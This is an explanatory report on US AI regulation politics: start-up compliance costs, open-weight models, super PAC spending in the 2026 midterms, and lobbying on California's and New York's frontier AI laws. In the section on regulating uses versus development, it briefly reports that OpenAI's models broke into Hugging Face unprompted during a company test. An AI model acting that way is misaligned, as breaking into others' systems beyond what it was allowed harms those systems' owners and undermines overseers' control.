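State politicians of both parties want to keep their power to regulate AI. In June 2026, 203 legislators from 42 states, including 98 Republicans, signed a letter opposing the leading draft of a federal law that would override state AI laws. Critics mainly fear that a single national standard would be weaker than what some states already have, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

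### The cost to start-ups

*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) gives a16z's fullest account of this argument. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, says that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance and a start-up can't. He argues that start-ups already struggle to get enough compute and skilled staff, and that if the law adds another fixed cost, fewer of them will build models and customers will have to choose among a few large companies. a16z told the White House that more than 5,000 new AI start-ups in the United States had raised money between 2013 and 2023, and credited start-ups with all the recent cutting-edge AI products.

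Perault wrote this eight months before California enacted SB 53, and the law's thresholds answer most of it. Here is what the law would ask of four imaginary companies:

| Company | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Sells a legal research app that runs on Claude | None |
| Trains its own model with 1.3 × 10^24 operations, as much as Trinity Large | None; it would need about 77 times as much compute to reach the threshold |
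| Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and has $100 million in revenue | Publish basic information, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk; the main fines don't apply |
| Trains the same model and has $600 million in revenue | All the duties, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, or about 0.17% of revenue |

The $500 million threshold limits the full duties to companies that can easily afford a few compliance staff. New York and Illinois use the same threshold. If anything, it gives smaller developers a slight advantage.

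The argument that regulation hurts start-ups is stronger in other cases. Colorado's original AI Act put duties on businesses that merely used certain AI systems, which could have been a real burden for a small firm. Start-ups also depend on the big laboratories' models, so they suffer when the government restricts one. After the export-control letter of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models, a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued. And an app company that grew fast and began training its own very large models could cross both of SB 53's thresholds within a few years. But SB 53 is still not a threat to the typical start-up, which will never train a model anywhere near that size.

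### Should the law govern uses or development?

Perault's other main argument is that the law should target people who misuse AI, not how developers build it. Legislators never regulated how engineers build computers, or the technical protocols behind websites and email. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, not the hammer's manufacturer. Similarly, fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI. Perault argues that rules about training compute don't help convict criminals, and would instead give prosecutors technical training and enforce existing laws.

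Sacks wants to rely on product liability, which would make a company pay when its defective product hurts someone, even if no one committed a crime. That would give developers a reason to be careful without officials having to decide in advance which models are safe.

This argument is convincing for fraud and discrimination, but much less so for the disasters that frontier laws are meant to prevent. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards. No AI company could pay for a pandemic. Once the possible damage exceeds everything a company owns, the threat of a lawsuit does little to make it more careful.

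The hammer comparison also looks weaker after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during the company's own test. Nobody had asked them to, so there was no criminal user to prosecute. a16z seems to accept part of this point, since the federal office it suggests could test whether a model can help with weapons or evade human control, which are abilities a model has before anyone uses it.

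The White House plan that Sacks promoted in March would also limit liability, by stopping states from penalising developers when someone else breaks the law with their product. A developer whose model helped a terrorist could then escape state penalties as well as regulation. Europe is about to test the liability approach. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that the EU's strict liability rules start on 9 December, but the AI Act will stay in force alongside them.

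### Would rules on developers end open-weight models?

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone download, run and change the models. Universities and start-ups can build on these models without depending on a big laboratory. *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, an a16z podcast (Perault and McCune, 2025), makes "how to keep open source open" one of its main subjects.

Once the weights are public, the developer can't see what people do with the model, restore safeguards that someone has removed, or switch it off. A law that held the developer responsible for all this would effectively ban publishing weights. American companies would stop publishing them, and everyone who wants an open model would build on a Chinese one. The Stanford Review already describes the gap between closed American models and open Chinese ones as narrowing rapidly.

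None of the three state laws goes that far. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which is open, is well below their compute threshold. The developer of a bigger open model would have to publish a safety framework and a report on the model's risks, but wouldn't need a way to recall the model. The EU exempts most open models from some of the paperwork. Nobody can recall published weights, which is surely a reason to test a powerful model more carefully before publishing it.

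The argument is much stronger against the shutdown orders in the AI Kill Switch Act, because no developer can switch off copies of its model on other people's computers. If Congress wants a law like that, it will have to decide how to treat open models, and a careless decision could well end them in the United States.

### China and the cost of delay

Sacks says the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). If he is right, a one-year wait for approval would erase the lead, and even a 30-day wait would use up 11% to 17% of it. American rules don't bind Chinese laboratories, so the dangerous models would arrive anyway, a little later, from developers who answer to the Chinese government. In his manifesto, Andreessen expresses a broader version of this fear, that democracies with weak technology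 lose to their autocratic rivals.

This is a serious argument against a slow approval system, and some politicians do want officials to be able to block releases. But it is a weak argument against the laws that states have passed. SB 53 doesn't make anyone wait, and a company can write a safety framework while it trains its next model. Even the federal review delays only the release of a finished model, so a 30-day review doesn't delay research by 30 days. China requires companies to get clearance before they open a chatbot to the public, and it has caught up to within months of the United States under that system.

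Some safety rules may even protect the American lead over China. The state laws require large developers to explain how they secure their models' weights, and a single theft of those weights could help a Chinese laboratory more than any delay caused by regulation would.

Sacks issued another warning after the Democrats won Congress in November 2026. He expects them to create a federal AI department that would hold up models until developers dealt with "disinformation", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), an article on a partisan site. The fear has some basis, since China's pre-launch tests are largely about political speech. Congress could guard against this by allowing officials to block a model only for dangers such as hacking and weapons, and by letting companies appeal to a court. The present state laws don't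 raise this concern because they give officials no power to block a model.

### Are the big laboratories trying to shut out rivals?

Opponents of regulation often say that the companies asking for it want to protect themselves from competition. Economists call this regulatory capture. Andreessen and Horowitz describe successful companies that "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by helping to write rules that newcomers can't meet. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reprints the remark. Anthropic could afford heavy regulation, since Common Dreams reports that it is preparing to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $2 trillion.

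In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google was pitching White House officials on an industry-funded standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that finished models would have to wait to be tested. Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk also objected, telling Trump they were worried about who would run the body and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Vice President JD Vance said that companies begging for regulation looked to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

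The charge that regulation is meant to keep start-ups out fits some rules better than others. It is hard to reconcile with the state laws, which put their heaviest duties on Anthropic and its largest competitors and spare small developers most of them. The charge is more plausible for a standards body, because people from the leading laboratories could design its tests around their own methods, and a long queue for testing would hurt a company with one model more than a company with ten. Anyone proposing such a body should have to explain how it would avoid these problems.

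Anthropic's lobbying is mixed evidence on whether it supports regulation in order to burden its rivals with paperwork. In *AI #191*, thezvi writes that a draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress leaked in October, and that it was similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. A company with that aim would be unlikely to propose a weaker bill, though it might still want to write the rules itself. The objectors Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are also enormous companies, and their chief executives were able to put their case directly to the president.

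In September, leaders of some AI companies called for a coordinated slowdown. Sacks answered that they didn't need Washington's permission. Bolt (2026) treats this reply as decisive in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. The reply is a fair challenge to any company that says its own work is too fast, but a company that slows down alone may lose ground, and competitors that agree among themselves to slow down risk breaking antitrust law. Those are good reasons to involve the government, whatever the companies' motives.

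### A divided industry

AI companies disagree about regulation. Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, part of the rival network, which opposes a federal override of state laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls such an override "too blunt". NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million in the midterms, while Leading the Future, which campaigns against regulation, spent at least $54 million.

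OpenAI has been on both sides. Semafor reports that OpenAI supported the draft executive order on frontier models, which Sacks, Zuckerberg and Musk persuaded the White House to call off in May 2026. At that time OpenAI was also pressing for new state rules, with the White House's approval. Yet its president was among the largest donors to Leading the Future, which wants federal law to replace state rules.

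OpenAI says the Brockmans gave the money in a personal capacity. Brockman wrote in 2025 that being in favour of AI "does not mean being anti-regulation". In September 2026 he signed the White House Accord for OpenAI. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that around the same time he told staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction". He didn't say he had changed his mind about the group's aims.

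Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, suggests that these positions don't contradict each other because OpenAI mainly wants to help write the rules, whether in Washington or in the states. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain everything. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once fought, while a16z, one of its investors, pays for a campaign to have Congress override such laws.

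## How much did the two sides spend on elections, and what did it achieve?

Leading the Future spent on the 2026 primaries and midterm elections, in which voters chose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Most of its candidates won, but it lost the autumn race on which it spent the most, and its largest attack campaign may have helped its target. Published totals for the two sides differ by tens of millions of dollars, mainly because some count money promised, some count donations and some count spending on advertisements.

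### How the industry network works

Leading the Future is a super PAC that passes money to two others. Think Big spends on races with Democratic candidates and American Mission on races with Republican ones, so that the network can have allies in Congress whichever party controls it. The network also includes a nonprofit, Build American AI. It doesn't have to name its donors, and it can run "issue ads" about a candidate's record on AI as long as they avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", according to NOTUS. In August 2026 the nonprofit said it would launch another super PAC, Building the Future, to support candidates who favour data centres (Sludge, 2026).

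Super PACs must name their donors, but it can still be hard to see where their money goes. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that Think Big and American Mission had put over 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*).

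Leading the Future is modelled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on the 2024 congressional elections and backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where they spent at least $100,000. They spent $40 million on defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic, and other politicians noticed. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, also works for Fairshake.

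Fairshake's advertisements rarely mentioned crypto, and Leading the Future's seldom mention AI. The Los Angeles Times calls this a deliberate strategy of talking about whatever already matters to voters. In Texas, American Mission praised Chris Gober, a Republican lawyer who had worked for Elon Musk, as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. In Manhattan, Think Big attacked the Democrat Alex Bores over immigration because he had once worked for Palantir, a contractor to the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Bores said he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is a donor to Leading the Future.

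The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI groups on both sides used bland names and ran advertisements that didn't mention AI. A voter could therefore watch a whole campaign without learning that AI policy was the reason for it.

### Money promised, raised and spent

| Group | Total it announced or put in | Spent for or against candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | More than $140 million | $37.3 million |
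| Public First | $80 million | $23.3 million |
| Meta's committees | $65 million | $1.9 million by June 2026 |
| Guardrails Alliance | No total announced | At least $1.5 million |

Leading the Future's super PACs have reported about $76 million from outside donors. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each and the Brockmans gave $25 million together, so four people supplied 99% of the total. Ron Conway gave $500,000, Lonsdale's company $250,000 and the AI search company Perplexity $100,000. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker that the writer Molly White compiles from FEC filings, gives a higher total of $80.8 million, but that figure seems to double-count a $5 million transfer from the main super PAC to Think Big.

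The network's own totals are much larger. It announced $125 million for the second half of 2025, while the main super PAC's filing for that period showed $50.3 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network claimed more than $140 million by April. Some of the difference may have been money promised rather than given. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* listed $50 million from Brockman, twice what he and his wife gave. But Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that Build American AI had about $50 million in the bank at the end of August, so a good part of the money was real, though the public can't find out who gave most of it.

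The $37.3 million in the table is independent expenditure, the legal term for money a group spends directly on supporting or opposing a candidate. It went to 50 races. Half supported Republicans, 28% supported Democrats, and 22% paid for attacks on Bores. Bloomberg's post-election figure of at least $54 million probably also includes salaries, polling and transfers to the nonprofit, because it is close to the difference between the $76 million the super PACs took in and the little over $20 million they had left.

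Public First has a similar structure. A nonprofit, Public First Action, funds one super PAC for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, run the network. By September Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. Most of the other donors are unknown. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) shows that the super PACs' filings do little to identify them, since 94% of the money the Republican arm had raised by the end of September came from the nonprofit.

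Anthropic attached a condition that nobody could use its gift on elections, but if the gift pays for a nonprofit's research and lobbying, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money, without that restriction, to the bipartisan super PAC.

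According to the filings, Leading the Future spent about 60% more than Public First on independent expenditures, the only measure that outsiders can check for both networks. Public First also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, but that narrows the gap only slightly. By contrast, Public First's own figure of more than $63 million would mean that it outspent Leading the Future.

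Meta concentrated on state politics. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a tracker of campaign filings, found that Meta had put $45 million into one committee and $20 million into another for California, and that both were dormant in June. Two smaller committees spent $1.9 million on state races in Texas and Illinois. Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organisers founded in June with money from technology workers to oppose candidates the AI industry supports, is tiny by comparison.

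Crypto money should be counted separately, although some of the same people gave it. Fairshake spent $166 million on the midterms, more than both AI networks combined. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, puts Andreessen and Horowitz's political giving at $116 million, but less than half of that went to Leading the Future. Elon Musk spent $445 million, mostly to elect Republicans. A combined total for "tech" would therefore be large but would show little about spending on AI regulation.

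### The primary in New York's 12th district

Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target in November 2025. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and an author of the RAISE Act, was running for an open House seat in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the June primary was almost certain to go to Congress.

Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores "wasn't even close to frontrunner status" when the super PAC targeted him. Bores immediately used the attention to tell voters that the AI industry was terrified of him.

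The group did mention AI in its first advertisement against him, saying his law would "crush innovation" and cost New York jobs. It also claimed that groups funded by the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried were backing him, which Popular Information found inaccurate. By February, Think Big had moved on to Palantir and immigration.

In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from FEC records that the two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores. About $8.2 million went to attacking him, and Public First's super PACs spent the other $13 million or so supporting him, though Bloomberg put their total at $15 million. Guardrails Alliance added about $285,000 in the last week, according to Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures*.

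Bores lost on 23 June to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher. With 85% of votes counted, Lasher had 39.1% and Bores 35%, according to the newsletter HR NEWS (2026). The governor, the retiring congressman and former mayor Michael Bloomberg all supported Lasher, and a super PAC that Bloomberg backed spent $10 million on him. The AI money favoured Bores by more than three to two, but total spending in the race did not favour him, as roughly $18 million went on attacking him or promoting Lasher.

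Leading the Future opposed Bores and he lost, but it is less clear that the group got what it wanted. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, so the district will still send a supporter of AI regulation to Congress. Vlasto's response to the result didn't celebrate it. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash to them brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin campaigns for AI regulation and so has an interest in this account, but Weigel had made much the same point seven months before the vote.

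Nobody can know how Bores would have done if the AI industry had ignored him. The attacks lost him some votes, but they gave him an issue to campaign on and probably brought in Public First's millions. On balance, the attacks may well have helped him, even though he lost.

### What the November results show

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. According to Bloomberg's count, published by NDTV Profit a few days later, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed had won (85%), as had 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). Two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled, including Cindy Hyde-Smith's Senate race in Mississippi. If its candidates won both, its total would rise to 43 of 48 (90%).

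These percentages are weak evidence of influence, because a group can get a high one by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. Suppose a group with no effect on voters backs 44 candidates in safe seats, each with a 95% chance of winning, and four in even races. It should expect about 44 winners (44 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.5 = 43.8), or 91%. Leading the Future's actual record is no better than the one in this invented example.

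The group's candidates mostly ran in races that favored them. After the first primaries in March, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) noted that three winners would run in safe Republican seats. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reported that the group's Senate picks included Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, both front-runners endorsed by President Trump.

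The better argument for Leading the Future's strategy is that the primary effectively decides who wins a safe seat, and money can matter more there because many voters don't know the candidates. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates the group supported had won their primaries and only one, Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, had lost, according to a CNBC article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. The group had spent $1.4 million on Jackson. But Public First had done about as well. Its candidates had won every primary it entered except Bores's, and both groups often chose candidates who were already ahead.

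Competitive general elections are a more useful test of what the money achieved. Leading the Future spent more than $500,000 each on Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and both lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Flint's district had looked reliably Republican in the spring. Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, won a hard race after Leading the Future spent about $300,000 on him in his primary. Public First also backed losing candidates, most of them Republicans.

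Even these races don't clearly show what the money achieved. The whole country swung towards the Democrats, so a Republican who lost with AI money would very likely have lost without it. The president's party usually loses midterms, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out.

For the same reason, the defeats do not show what voters thought of AI policy. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had voting records and statements favourable to the AI industry. This means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records.

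Some of the winners, including Wiener and Manny Rutinel, will bring knowledge of AI law to Congress. Rutinel worked on Colorado's AI Act as a state legislator. Public First supported both men.

### South Carolina and the retreat from close races

In contested general elections, the AI industry spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". American Mission and Building the Future supported Graham in the final weeks, but she lost.

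Reports differ on how much the two super PACs spent. NDTV Profit reported more than $4.1 million, Newsweek $4.5 million, and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, $4.8 million. Citation Needed's tracker showed $5.2 million in late November. The figures likely differ because super PACs were still reporting their last purchases when the first articles appeared, so the latest figure is probably the best. Super PACs can't give to candidates, and these two bought their own advertising, although Newsweek writes as if Graham had received the money.

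Carson concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you", but one race in a Democratic landslide can't establish that. The race does show that $5 million wasn't enough to protect a senator whose opponent had made the industry's support an issue.

Elsewhere both networks mostly avoided close races. They had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, Sledge found. Public First had spent $1.1 million on general elections of any kind, and Leading the Future $7.4 million. Leading the Future still had $34 million, and had once planned to spend up to $125 million on candidates.

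There are two explanations for this, and both could be true. Leading the Future says its money does most good in primaries. Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised the data centre boom. The first explains why the group spent early, but it explains less well why the group finished the year with $20 million unspent while its candidates were in trouble. Some of its supporters had also lost enthusiasm. Conway said through a spokesman in October that he wouldn't donate again, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

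Meanwhile, Build American AI was starting an advertising and local organising campaign in favour of data centres, beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Much of that spending will never appear in FEC records, so the fall in reported spending may overstate how far the industry withdrew.

### What voters think about AI

Polls help explain why Fairshake's method worked less well for AI. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. A Pew poll found that Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI (both polls cited in Gold 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). By May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community. In NBC's November exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do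 society more harm than good.

Most people had no strong feelings about crypto in 2024, so a candidate gained little by attacking the industry behind the advertisements. Candidates could, however, make the AI industry's spending a campaign issue, as Andrews and Bores both did.

Voters may dislike AI, but HR NEWS notes that they don't yet rank it high among the issues that decide their votes. Data centres may be an exception, because people connect them with electricity bills and their own neighbourhoods. Stan reports that on election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But a politician can't safely assume that someone who votes against a data centre also cares whether OpenAI must report an incident within 72 hours.

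### Can the money work even when it loses?

A super PAC can help its donors without winning elections. If a legislator drops a bill to avoid an $8 million attack, the donors get what they wanted without spending anything, and no filing records it. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation told the Los Angeles Times in February that members of both parties were "scared" of another Fairshake. Public First made removing that threat a goal, and Carson told NOTUS that he wanted candidates to stop fearing that "the Death Star" would turn up if they so much as raised AI policy.

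There are signs that politicians became less afraid of the AI industry's super PACs during 2026. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked AI money in his campaign and won his state Senate race in June. Illinois's governor signed the country's first frontier audit law less than two weeks after Bores lost. By then, Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* had quoted Calvin as saying that politicians no longer seemed particularly afraid of Leading the Future.

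The candidates the group supported did not always agree with it, either. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats it supported most heavily, wants "federal guardrails".

This evidence is limited because it comes from people who spoke up. Any legislator the money did frighten would have said nothing, and would look the same as one who was never interested in AI. Fiefia and Wiener were also unusually committed to the subject, so their willingness to take on the industry is weak evidence about a typical member of Congress, who has many other issues to deal with.

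Better evidence would come from comparing legislators who faced a difficult primary with those who were retiring or had no serious challenger. Researchers could take members who had shown an interest in AI before November 2025, when Leading the Future named Bores, and track which bills they sponsored afterwards. If the threat worked, members facing a difficult primary should have backed away more often. The comparison would have to account for public opinion, which was pushing everyone towards regulation at the same time and could hide a real effect. Interviews with staff who had watched a member abandon a bill would also help.

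Until someone does that work, we can only estimate the size of the deterrent. It is probably weaker than at the start of 2026. Leading the Future's remaining $20 million would pay for about two more campaigns like the one against Bores, and legislators now know that Public First might respond by spending more. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to be much more frightened of voters than of AI money.

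But the industry can stop a bill without frightening most of Congress. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one, and a president can veto it. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out the 60-vote requirement after the election. For a group that mainly wants to prevent or soften legislation, access to a few dozen members in safe seats could be more useful than a victory in South Carolina.

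## Did lobbying weaken particular laws and orders?

Access to politicians helps the AI industry only if laws and orders turn out differently because of it. Showing that requires the text from before and after a change, evidence of who asked for the change, and a way to rule out other explanations, which is usually the hardest part. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, repeat a warning from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that a match between a rule and one group's wishes doesn't by itself establish capture.

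Wei, Ezell and colleagues define "regulatory capture" in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. A company that persuades a legislator to drop a badly drafted clause has influenced the law, but this is not capture unless the change goes against the public interest.

Evidence of influence is strong when a document or someone involved in the decision links a change in the law or order to a lobbyist's request. It is partial when the text changed the way lobbyists wanted but something else could explain the change about as well. It is weak when companies only had access to officials or benefited from the result.

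### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million in damage. It would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year and to be able to shut a model down completely.

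The start-up incubator Y Combinator and a16z led the investors' campaign against the bill. Y Combinator organised a letter in which more than a hundred founders said the bill would damage California's technology economy. Wiener accused both firms of spreading falsehoods, including the claim that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee a harm. Meta argued that the bill would discourage companies from publishing open models. OpenAI wrote in August that the federal government, not a state, should deal with such risks. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi also opposed it.

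The clearest evidence that a company influenced the bill's text, however, concerns Anthropic. In July 2024 it asked for changes, objecting in particular to a new state agency for frontier models and to penalties for poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. On 15 August a committee adopted amendments that removed the agency, sharply limited those penalties, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Wiener said publicly that the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry.

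That is strong evidence of influence by Anthropic, which later became Public First's largest known funder. Anthropic then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. One can defend the changes as improvements, but they weakened the bill.

Newsom vetoed it anyway on 29 September. In his veto message he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, which was close to a16z's argument for regulating uses. But he rejected OpenAI's main point, writing that a California-only approach might well be warranted while Congress failed to act.

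His objection about size looks less convincing in hindsight, because he signed SB 53 a year later and it also covers only the largest models. What changed most was the burden on the companies:

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
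| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No |
| Incident report | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days for most incidents |
| Maximum fine for a model with $100 million in training compute | $10 million, then $30 million for a later violation | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047's larger fines applied only when a violation caused serious harm or created an imminent threat. Even so, most of the provisions SB 53 dropped would have constrained a developer that didn't want to be careful.

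There is only partial evidence that the opponents caused the veto. They had asked for one, and two weeks before it Newsom told a technology conference that he worried about a "chilling effect", especially on open-source developers, which was the argument investors and Meta had made. But senior politicians in his own party had also opposed the bill, and he may simply have agreed with them.

It is similarly hard to tell whether lobbying weakened SB 53. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended greater transparency, which became the basis of the new law. One of the group's leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047, and a16z had invested in her company. These are reasonable objections to the process, but the experts also saw value in outside assessment, which SB 53 doesn't require, so their advice can't account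 for everything the legislature left out.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on it. Technology trade groups and investors lobbied against the bill, and Leading the Future began its campaign against Alex Bores while Hochul was still deciding. In December, the press reported that Hochul had proposed replacing most of the bill's text with that of California's SB 53. She and the bill's sponsors then agreed on a compromise, which the legislature enacted as amendments in early 2026.

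| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Version agreed at signing in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Size of the disaster the law is meant to prevent | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
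| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New state office | No | Yes, with power to make rules |

The loss of the release ban and the 90% cut in fines are the obvious concessions. A less visible one is the change to the definition of an incident. The June bill, borrowing from SB 1047, would have required a developer to report any episode in which a model autonomously did something other than what a user had asked, if the episode gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was hurt. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would have had a good chance of meeting that test, but it falls outside the definition that New York took from California.

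Hochul got some provisions into the law that the legislature's bill lacked, most importantly an office that can demand more information from companies. She said the rewrite was meant to create a common standard with California, which fits the text well, since nearly every cut brought the bill closer to SB 53. Companies that complain about a patchwork of state laws also say they want a common standard, so it is almost impossible to separate the governor's reason from the industry's request.

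The evidence of influence is therefore partial. The opponents wanted a veto and didn't get one, but the final law requires much less of them than the bill did. If lobbying helped to narrow California's law, it also helped to narrow New York's, which adopted the same approach without opponents having to win the argument again. President Trump's order against state AI laws, which he signed about a week before Hochul acted, may also have pushed her toward a narrower law.

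### The cancelled signing in Washington

The federal order on frontier models is easier to judge because someone leaked the draft. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints it in full, so anyone can compare it with the order Trump signed on 2 June 2026.

The Washington Post reported that officials had worked on the draft for weeks with extensive input from technology executives. The draft would have let developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other partners. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported it, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). But others in the industry wanted a shorter period, and Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that companies pushed for 14 days.

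The White House planned the signing for the afternoon of Thursday 21 May. David Sacks, who was no longer Trump's AI adviser, had taken part in a review of the draft that week, and officials believed he would support it. On Wednesday night he began to warn that a voluntary review might one day become mandatory. According to a senior White House official quoted in Politico's *White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, he called Trump the next morning "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it". *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

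People who gave their names tell a somewhat different story from those who didn't:

| Question | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Why did Trump cancel? | Trump said parts of the order could have got in the way of the American lead over China | Sacks's call; Trump "just hates regulation"; some chief executives couldn't attend |
| Did Elon Musk help to stop it? | Musk said he spoke to Trump only after Trump had declined to sign | Musk was among those who persuaded the White House |
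| Did Mark Zuckerberg? | Meta said he spoke to Trump only afterwards | Zuckerberg was among them too |
| What did Sacks want changed? | Sacks called the cut from 90 to 30 days a "game changer" | He secured the cut |

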